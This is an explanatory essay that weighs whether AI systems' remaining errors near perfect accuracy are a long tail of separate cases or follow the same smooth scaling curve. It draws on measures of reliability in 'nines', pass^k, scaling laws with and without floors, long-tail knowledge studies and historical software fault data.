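# Whether removing the last few percent of AI errors differs in kind from gaining abilities

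## What is being asked, and how error is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet they still make mistakes that most people would not make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two. Its examples of recent progress include a proof, which a computer can check line by line, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Its test of elementary questions includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but AI models (the trained programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT) from several companies get it wrong.

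AI systems often reach 90 or 95 percent accuracy on a task quickly and then keep making occasional mistakes. One view is that these mistakes come from a long tail of different cases, each rare, that together make up a substantial share of what a system encounters. On this view, training ever larger models will not eliminate the mistakes, because the cases have too little in common. The other view is that error keeps falling along the same smooth curve that produced the ability, and the last few percent only seem harder to remove because percentages are a poor measure of progress near 100.

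A model that makes a mistake in one of every twenty tasks can draft letters for someone who reads them before sending, but nobody would let it run a payroll alone. If the smooth curve continues, making a model reliable enough to run payroll will mostly take time and money. Otherwise, it will take a different kind of work.

### Accuracy, error rate and nines

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, and the error rate is the share that fail, or one minus accuracy. The same improvement can look very different depending on which measure is used. A system that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy gains nine points, the same as one that improves from 50% to 59%. But over 1,000 requests, the first improvement cuts failures from 100 to 10, a tenfold reduction, while the second only cuts them from 500 to 410.

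Engineers have a unit for this. A nine is one tenfold cut in the error rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. As a formula:

nines = −log₁₀(1 − accuracy)

The formula also covers the values in between, so 95% is 1.3 nines. *Nines of Reliability*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, compares two improvements of one percentage point each. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much. The second step adds more because it halves the number of failures, while the first removes only one failure in 38.

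People who keep large computer services running use the same unit. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, gives the example of a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day. A target of 99.99% allows 250 of them to fail, while a target of 90% would allow 250,000. Google's engineers admit that this count is crude, since it treats a new user's failed sign-up the same as a failed check for new email. An AI model's error rate also depends on the mix of tasks, so it rises when users bring harder questions, even if the model hasn't changed.

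Each additional nine of accuracy also takes roughly ten times as many questions to measure. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 99% accuracy fails about ten and a model with 99.9% accuracy fails about one, and a difference of one failure could easily be luck. Even a perfect score doesn't establish 99.9% accuracy, because a model with a true error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of answering all 1,000 questions correctly.

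### When a test stops separating models

Most accuracy figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes what typically happens to a benchmark. Researchers publish it when the best models score below 50%. Scores rise and then level off, often around 90 to 95%. People then call the benchmark saturated, blame the remaining errors on faults in the answer key, and move on to something harder.

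"Saturated" also has a more exact meaning. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close together that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Akhtar and colleagues measure closeness by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the top scores are close together but far below the highest level, they call the benchmark stagnated instead, and a new kind of model may well make it useful again.

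Saturation in this sense concerns how well a test can rank models. Models may still make errors on a saturated test, and their error rates may still be falling. Akhtar and colleagues remark that a valid benchmark can count as "solved" once it is saturated. Vendrow and colleagues object to treating saturated benchmarks this way, because it leaves developers with no reason to work on the last 5%. They report the number of errors instead of accuracy, because accuracy barely differs between models that all score in the high nineties.

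### Compute, power laws and floors

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Scaling means using more of it, usually to train a larger model on more data. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI that was updated in November 2026, the compute behind the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

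The smooth curve in the dispute is normally a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always divides the other by a fixed factor. For error and compute it looks like this:

error rate = a × compute^(−b)

Here a is a constant that sets the starting level, and the exponent b sets how steeply error falls. Adding a nine takes 10 times the compute if b is 1, 100 times if b is 0.5, and 10,000 times if b is 0.25. On ordinary axes the curve drops fast and then seems to go flat, which is one reason people speak of a plateau. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, it is a straight line.

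A floor is a level below which measured error does not fall, however much compute is added. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two versions. Both start at 90% accuracy with b at 0.5, and one has a floor of 0.5%.

| Compute (start = 1) | Accuracy, no floor | Error rate, no floor | Nines, no floor | Error rate, with floor | Nines, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
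| 100 | 99% | 1% | 2 | 1.45% | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 0.60% | 2.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 0.51% | 2.29 |

Without the floor, every hundredfold increase in compute adds exactly one nine. With the floor, the first hundredfold increase adds most of a nine and the last adds almost nothing, so the line flattens on logarithmic axes. In the second row, however, the two error rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which a test of 1,000 questions could easily miss. At the pace of compute growth Epoch AI reports, each row would come a little under three years after the previous one.

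One source of an error floor is a faulty answer key, because even a perfect model would lose marks on every question with a wrong key. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes another source, the task itself. The right output is uncertain before anyone sees the input, and the input removes some fraction of that uncertainty. Majumdar calls this fraction the reliability ceiling and proves that no model can exceed it, whatever its size or design, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacked.

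Majumdar splits the shortfall into two parts. The first is missing context that somebody could supply. For example, a doctor can order another test, and a programmer can ask what an unclear specification meant. The second is real ambiguity, as in creative writing, where readers differ and no fact settles who is right. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither problem, so their ceiling is 100%. The ceiling is a share of uncertainty, not of correct answers, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that accuracy must stop at 90%. The distinction between gaps that more information would close and gaps that nothing would close still applies to error rates.

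### One attempt or several

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Researchers therefore use three related measures. Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do.

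*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to test customer-service agents, which are models that act through software such as a flight-booking system. Researchers on code generation already used pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. One success is enough for code because automatic tests can pick out the program that works, but a traveller whose booking goes wrong is not helped by the agent's success with someone else's booking.

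The two measures can give very different results for the same model on the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, its attempts are independent, and k is 4. All four attempts fail with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so pass@4 is 99.99%, or four nines. All four succeed with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so pass^4 is about 65.6%, or less than half a nine.

Benchmarks average these figures over many problems, and models with the same average pass@1 can differ in pass@k and pass^k. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 90% of the time, while another always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Both have an average pass@1 of 90%. The first model has the pass@4 of 99.99% and pass^4 of 65.6% worked out above. For the second, both are 90%, because repeated attempts always give the same result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) accordingly treats a pass^k far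 below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on the path a model happens to take.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate, so researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from repeated runs. They run a problem n times, count c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success (for pass@k) or only successes (for pass^k). With nine successes in ten runs, every group of four contains a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Of the 210 possible groups, 126 contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60%. Both estimates differ somewhat from the true values above because they come from only ten runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when all n runs succeed, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of zero, although the true success rate may still be below 100%. The paper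 also notes that pass@k describes a model as it stands and does not predict or limit what further training could achieve.

### Four things that "differs in kind" can mean

People who assert or deny that the last few percent of errors are a different kind of problem often mean different things by it. The dispute involves at least four claims, about cost, means, make-up and direction.

*Cost* is whether each nine takes more resources than the one before. The answer depends partly on the scale used. In the table without a floor, each nine multiplies compute by 100, so the increase is constant on a logarithmic scale. In plain amounts, the second nine takes 99 further units of compute and the third takes 9,900. People who agree that reliability is hard to achieve still disagree about its cost. Google's engineers write that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous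 one, while Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

The value of each additional nine also matters. Google's engineers give the example of a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request has equal value. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, and by the same arithmetic the next nine would be worth $90. A company may therefore stop paying for more nines long before it becomes unable to add them.

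The question of *means* is whether general scaling delivers the next nine of reliability or each case needs its own repair. Scaling is general when developers train a bigger or better model without looking at any particular failure. Repair is finding a particular failure, working out its cause and fixing that cause. Princeton researchers who track the reliability of AI agents write that scaling alone will not be enough and call for targeted changes to design and training. The distinction is not sharp, because a company that gathers every failure its users report and trains its next model on all of them is repairing cases by a general method, and supporters of either view could claim the result.

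*Make-up* is whether the failures have many unrelated causes or a few shared ones. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1%. If the errors have a hundred equally common causes, removing one lowers the rate to 0.99%, and developers must remove ninety to reach 0.1%, a gain of one nine. If a single cause, such as misreading dates, produces 90% of the errors, removing it is enough to reach 0.1%. Calling errors a "long tail" is primarily a claim about their make-up. People who use the term usually go on to make a claim about means, which needs a separate argument.

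*Direction* is whether error keeps falling as scale grows, levels off at a floor, or rises. The last case is called inverse scaling, where performance on a task gets worse as models become larger or reason for longer. The overall error rate can fall even while error on one type of question rises. If that type makes up 1% of a test, and a larger model fails all of these questions where a smaller one failed half, that adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate, which can still drop from 5% to 2% because of improvement on the other questions.

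Almost any combination of the four can hold without the others. Someone who expects a power law with a small exponent will say that the last nines require an enormous increase in scale but nothing else. Karpathy holds that each nine takes the same amount of work and also talks of "pockets of behavior that need patching", which is close to the opposite view. Both might say that the last few percent are a different problem, but an experiment could prove one of them right without testing the other's reasons.

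## The case that the last errors are a different problem

Andrej Karpathy's view of the last few percent comes from his experience with self-driving cars. He told Patel in October 2025 that around 2014 he rode in an early car from the project that became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. The car drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was almost ready. He later led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and three years after leaving he still called the problem unfinished. He explains that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the first. He loosely estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

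Karpathy describes much of that work as patching. A demonstration takes place under a few conditions, but people use a product in many more situations, and engineers have to find and fix the separate ones where it fails. He expects the same wherever failure has grave consequences, including in serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal records of millions of people.

Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes a similar argument about coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with little supervision. Gorman, who trains software developers, argues that going from 90% to 99% is a tenfold improvement, "just as hard as it was to get to 90%", and that 99.9% is just as hard again. According to Gorman, teams that spend N years getting a technology to 90% often wrongly assume that the last 10% will take another tenth of N. So when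 people see agents build a web browser that more or less works, they expect one that really works within months.

### Constant work or rising work

Later in the same post, Gorman writes that effort rises exponentially as reliability approaches 100%. This is very different from the earlier claim, though people often confuse the two. If every nine takes the same work, three nines take three times the work of the first, and a team of fixed size adds nines at a steady pace. If every nine takes ten times the work of the one before, three nines take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 times the work of the first, and each nine takes more work than all the earlier ones combined.

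Kevin Kelly's essay *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, mentions both versions and argues that in either case the next nine requires a new method. For example, raising a service's uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% requires more backup systems, closer monitoring and different work habits.

The difference in cost still matters, because constant work per nine is a fairly hopeful claim. If error follows a power law, each nine multiplies the compute, so a developer who could buy every nine for the same fixed amount would be doing better than the smooth curve. Engineering work and compute are different quantities, of course, but a constant price per nine doesn't by itself suggest a new kind of problem. If the last errors are different, it is because of what the work consists of. The argument for that has three premises and a conclusion:

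1. Models learn common cases first.
2. The cases that remain are rare and unlike one another.
3. Repairing one of them teaches a model little about the next.
4. Progress therefore slows to the pace at which developers can find and repair cases.

### What models learn first

The classic evidence that models do best on common cases comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For the question of where Dante was born, those were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model in BLOOM, an open family whose training text is public, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

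To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people who answered with the background text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and barely changed on questions with few, which the model had already answered badly. The document count is rough, since only a third of the counted documents in a manual check contained enough to answer the question. But the retraining makes it hard to doubt that frequency itself matters.

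Larger models also did better on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. But the line was so shallow that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to do well, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM. The line never went flat, which supports the smooth-curve view, and the estimate is a poor guide to what a current model needs because it came from 2022 models answering from memory. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist even though scaling has improved average performance.

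### How much is still unseen

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation will be a new kind of case is about the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind.

Suppose a company logs 1,000 failures of its model and sorts them by cause. Five common causes account for 300 failures, another 120 causes account for 500, and 200 causes appear once each. The estimate is 200 divided by 1,000, so about one in five future failures will have a cause that is not in the log. This is because 200 of the logged failures each have a cause that none of the other 999 share. A fifth of the failures would therefore have had a new cause for someone who had seen all the others, and the next failure is about as likely to have one.

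If the company now repairs all 325 known causes perfectly, an error rate of 5% falls to about 1%, a gain of 0.7 nines. The remaining failures have causes that nobody has seen. There must be many such causes, because one behind even 1% of failures would almost certainly have turned up in a log of 1,000 failures.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and keep coming from the same mix of causes, which stops being true when users start asking for new things. The estimate also depends on how the company groups the failures in its log. If engineers discover that 150 of the 200 one-off failures come from misreading tables, only 50 causes still appear once, and the estimate drops from 20% to 5%. Failures that look unrelated are therefore weak evidence of a long tail until somebody has looked for shared causes.

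### A minimum error rate for rare facts

Some facts have no shared cause, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the Good-Turing estimate to set a minimum rate of hallucinations, or plausible false statements, on facts like these. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. A base model has finished only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text.

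The argument starts with people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. The share of facts that appear only once estimates how often such people come up. A base model imitates text, so it states a date for them about as often as real text would. It has no information to help it choose among 365 dates, so it is nearly always wrong.

To prove this for any base model, whatever its design, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and rejects it otherwise. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate, minus some corrections. On facts with no pattern a judge can only guess and is wrong half the time, so the model's own error rate on those facts is close to 100%. For a whole collection of such facts, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

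error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, m at 364 and N at 100 million, the corrections for m and N subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18% before subtracting δ. With only a million examples, the correction for N is about 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

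The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often things occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small for base models because further training would raise or lower a whole group of probabilities if that improved the model's predictions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also relied on calibration but did not allow for the answer "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that earlier bound weakens as the training text grows relative to the number of possible statements missing from it, and eventually guarantees nothing without an added assumption about probabilities.

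The bound also gives little information about finished products, because developers train base models further, which can break calibration. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be more accurate, since an unanswered question still counts as a failed attempt. The bound establishes that learning from text leaves a predictable share of arbitrary facts unlearned. It is less clear how far this applies to mistakes in reasoning or programming, because those tasks have patterns.

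### The precedent of IBM's software faults

Software engineers dealt with long tails of rare faults decades before large language models. In 1984 Ed Adams published a study that traced reported failures in nine of IBM's most widely used products to the faults in the code that caused them. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones 2020) points out that few such studies were possible because most fault records don't show how much people used the software. IBM had the figures because it charged customers by machine usage. Pooling usage across machines also reveals very rare faults. A fault that occurs once every 5,000 years on a single machine will occur about once a year across 5,000 machines.

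*Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints Adams's data. The table below gives the averages for the nine products, with faults grouped by how long a typical user would wait between failures caused by a given fault.

| Years of use between failures | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures users would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
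| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults were so rare that a typical user would meet any given one once in 5,000 years. The distribution was almost the same in all nine products, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one program. But these rarest faults together caused less than 1% of failures, while the two most frequent groups, 1.4% of the faults, caused 53.7%. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) cites Adams for the finding that a small proportion of faults causes most failures. The rare faults become a substantial share of failures only after engineers have removed the frequent ones.

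We can also use the table to estimate roughly how many repairs each nine would require. If engineers had known every fault and removed them in order of frequency, fixing the first 16% or so would have eliminated 90% of failures. Eliminating 99% would have meant fixing about 64% of the faults, so the second nine requires three times as many additional repairs as the first. But engineers have to wait for a fault to cause a failure before they know about it, and the rarest faults take a thousand times longer to do so than those that cause one every five years.

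Patching can also do damage. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else.

### How finding failures sets the pace

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from the testing of a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054 units, less than a fourfold improvement for almost twelve times the running time. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

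*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, mid-1990s work by Brady, Anderson and Ball, argues that in large systems the chance of failure falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests. Each further nine of reliability then takes ten times as much testing. This is the stronger of Gorman's two claims, and it is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work. Both can hold only if the same engineering effort yields ten times as much testing for each further nine, for instance because a company has ten times as many cars on the road or ten times as many users sending reports. A fast-growing company might manage that for a few nines.

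### Whether one repair helps with the next

All this assumes that developers repair faults one at a time. They mostly do in ordinary software, because correcting one line of code doesn't affect an unrelated fault elsewhere. But one round of training changes a model's behaviour on many inputs at once.

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect that learning one rare case helps little with others. It considers programs that learn to sort examples into classes, such as photographs by species. A program memorises an example if it gives that example's label after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. Suppose the training set has one photograph of an unusual-looking bird. The training set doesn't show whether the bird is a one-off or the only sample of a rare variety that will turn up again. If many varieties are this rare,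 Feldman argues, a program must memorise such examples to get close to the best achievable accuracy. As far as the theory goes, each memorised example helps only with its own variety.

Feldman's result is about the best a learner can do when rare groups share nothing useful, but real cases often share a good deal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea more hopefully, suggesting that models can combine rare examples they have memorised. For instance, a model that learned an unusual date format from one document and an unusual currency from another might handle the first invoice it sees that contains both.

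Letter counting is a clearer case of one change removing many errors. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time, though the correct answer is one. A word-by-word log of such mistakes would have a very long tail, because English has hundreds of thousands of words. But a large part of the trouble is that models receive text in chunks rather than single letters, here D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. The same procedure works for any other word, so the errors don't have to be fixed one word at a time.

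Even errors about arbitrary facts, where knowing one fact doesn't help with the next, have general remedies. One is retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on how often a fact appeared in training. Some dependence remained because the search worked somewhat better for common facts. A model can also learn to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and that one habit applies to millions of facts. Kalai and colleagues partly blame tests for the persistence of guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it guesses.

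Software engineering has its own example of a general remedy. Cobb and Mills, who discuss Adams's data, wanted programmers to prevent faults instead of endlessly patching them. Programmers would reason through each part of a program to show that it matches its specification before anyone runs it. Cobb and Mills report that this left two to five repairs per thousand lines of code for later stages, compared with 10 to 30 after ordinary debugging. They were promoting the method and chose which projects to list, so the size of the gain is open to doubt. But the method prevented many different kinds of faults without programmers knowing in advance what any of them would be.

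Patel put a similar objection to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already have from general training. A model that understands what someone waving at traffic from the roadside means doesn't need training on that scene. Moving such a model into a new line of work might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

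Karpathy doubted how much models learn without targeted work and said they still have many gaps to fill. But he granted that self-driving may have been harder in one respect, because a special-purpose system doesn't emerge from general training at scale. If so, a general model may need less patching for each nine of reliability than his years at Tesla suggest.

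## The case that error keeps falling smoothly with compute

On the opposing view, general training has been removing errors all along, and nothing happens at 90 or 95 percent accuracy to stop it. If error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3, each doubling of compute removes about 19% of the remaining failures. A doubling therefore adds 7.5 points of accuracy when the error rate is 40%, just under one point when it is 5%, and about a fifth of a point when it is 1%. Every doubling removes the same share of failures, even though progress would seem to have almost stopped to someone who watched only the accuracy.

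Slower gains near perfect accuracy are therefore not in themselves evidence of a long tail. If most errors beyond some accuracy came from a different kind of problem, the line on logarithmic axes might bend at that point, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### The law for loss

The first measurements were of loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model's loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With natural logarithms, which all the formulas below use, a model that gave every correct piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

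In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data in several fields, including translation and speech recognition. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar laws relating language models' loss to model size, data and compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), calls the existence of such laws "a remarkably consistent empirical finding".

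The law for compute, as Zhao (2026) gives it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain which dish follows the words "she ordered the". The rest of the loss falls as a power law in C, and its exponent α corresponds to b in the earlier formula for error.

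However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with whether a model can do a sum or book the right flight. The view that error keeps falling smoothly therefore requires a similar law for accuracy.

### From loss to accuracy

Researchers at Apple skipped the loss and related accuracy directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used this formula:

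−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

When accuracy is high, −log(accuracy) nearly equals the error rate. At 90% accuracy it is 0.105 and the error rate is 0.100; at 99% it is 0.01005 and the error rate is 0.01. The formula therefore becomes error ≈ A·C^(−α) at high accuracy, which is a power law with no floor. On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. This multiplies every error rate on a test by the same number, so the exponent doesn't change.

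Other researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. *Universal scaling law* (2026) notes that earlier work found such curves both in pretraining, the first stage of training, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. For a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the error rate is:

error rate = 1 / (1 + k·C^b)

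When k·C^b is much larger than 1, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and error is close to (1/k)·C^(−b). At 90% accuracy, this approximation gives an error of 11.1% instead of 10%, and at 99% it gives 1.01% instead of 1%. So under both formulas, error falls as a power law in the last few percent.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read). They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering science questions, trivia, mathematics and programming. To check the formula, they fitted it to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more operations. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The smallest gap was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions,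 and the largest was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They also tried a more flexible formula that lets the curve bend once. Its average miss was slightly larger, 2.5 points, which favours the simple curve. But the flexible formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, including SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, the three where the models scored highest. (PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.)

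Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks where the models scored well below 90%. The study reports each prediction error both in points and as a percentage of the true accuracy, and dividing the first by the second implies that the larger models scored about 93% on SciQ and no more than about 81% on any other benchmark. A formula that works between 30% and 80% may still work at 99%, but only SciQ comes close to testing that.

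Different curves can also match the same measurements. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to scores during reinforcement learning. Both matched the data well over the fitted range, but the better predictor of later scores varied between training runs and benchmarks.

### Whether the curve has a floor

Krajewski and colleagues assumed that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy. To test this, they added a constant E to the formula, which capped accuracy at e^(−E), and fitted E to the data. The best fit still had a ceiling of 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks. The fitted ceilings were 90.3% on PIQA, 91.2% on HellaSwag and 94.7% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The other two were 77.6% and 51%, which the researchers consider unlikely to be correct because the models used for the fit were still far from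 a perfect score.

Allowing a ceiling reduced the predictions' average miss from 1.5 points to 0.2 on PIQA and from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag. On LAMBADA the miss fell by only 0.9 points, and it changed about as much on some benchmarks where the fitted ceiling was 100% and only the fitting procedure differed. So the results support a ceiling on two benchmarks, and faulty answer keys might explain both ceilings.

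A fitted ceiling can also depend on the model's training. On MATH500, a mathematics test, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found a ceiling of 90.4% for a model trained on mathematics and code. For a model trained on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts larger models' scores by giving smaller models hints, also uses a curve that can level off below 100%.

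Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found much lower ceilings in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested Pythia, a family of older open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model attempted every problem at least 16,000 times. For each number of attempts k, they then fitted a floor plus a power law in compute to −log(pass@k).

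| Test | Attempts | Exponent α | Fitted floor of −log(pass@k) | Highest pass@k the floor allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.12 | about 2 | about 14% |
| GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.38 | about 0 | about 100% |
| MATH | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.45 | about 64% |

On GSM8K the floor disappears by about 100 attempts. A problem that a model solves once in a hundred tries counts almost entirely as a failure at one attempt and almost entirely as a success at 10,000. The exponent also rises, so performance improves faster with training compute when the model has many tries. Reliability on a single attempt, however, corresponds to the first row, which has the smallest exponent and the highest floor.

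The 14% ceiling can't be a limit of the task, because Krajewski and colleagues' larger models solved roughly 58% of GSM8K problems with about as much compute as the largest Pythia model. The ceiling must therefore come from the Pythia models and the way their developers trained them.

The evidence for a floor looks stronger in models that answer questions about images. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters on high-resolution pictures. They fitted this formula to the error rate:

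error rate = E + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the size of the language component and R is the number of tokens that represent the picture. The formula has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law for loss, with R in place of the amount of training data. It explained about 90% of the variation in error. The floor E was 1% or less in 72% of the fits for perception tasks and in 53% for reasoning tasks. But in 20% of the perception fits and 33% of the reasoning fits, the floor was at least 20%.

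Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through five series of models. In 30.7% of these cases, accuracy averaged below 20% over all model sizes and image resolutions. The average probability of the right answer in these cases was only 1.4 points higher in the quarter of settings with the most compute than in the quarter with the least. For questions whose accuracy averaged between 20% and 90%, it was 23.9 points higher.

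Models kept getting these questions wrong while the overall error followed a smooth formula. But a floor fitted to models of up to 72 billion parameters doesn't establish what a much larger or differently trained model could do. The average also includes the smallest models and the blurriest pictures, so the low-scoring group may contain a few questions that the best combination of model and picture answers correctly.

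### The price of a nine

If error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, and has no floor, then each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires multiplying compute by 10^(1/α). This factor depends only on the exponent α, so it is the same for every nine. In this respect the last few percent of errors are no different from the earlier ones, but the factor can be enormous.

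The table below shows the compute required at several exponents. The last column lists benchmarks from Krajewski and colleagues, whose fitted exponents range from about 0.13 to 0.37. The years are based on training compute continuing to grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading language models.

| Exponent α | Compute for one more nine | Years at fivefold growth | Benchmark with about this exponent |
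|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2.9 | none |
| 0.37 | about 500 times | 3.9 | GSM8K |
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times | 4.8 | HellaSwag |
| 0.18 | about 360,000 times | 7.9 | ARC-Easy (school science) |
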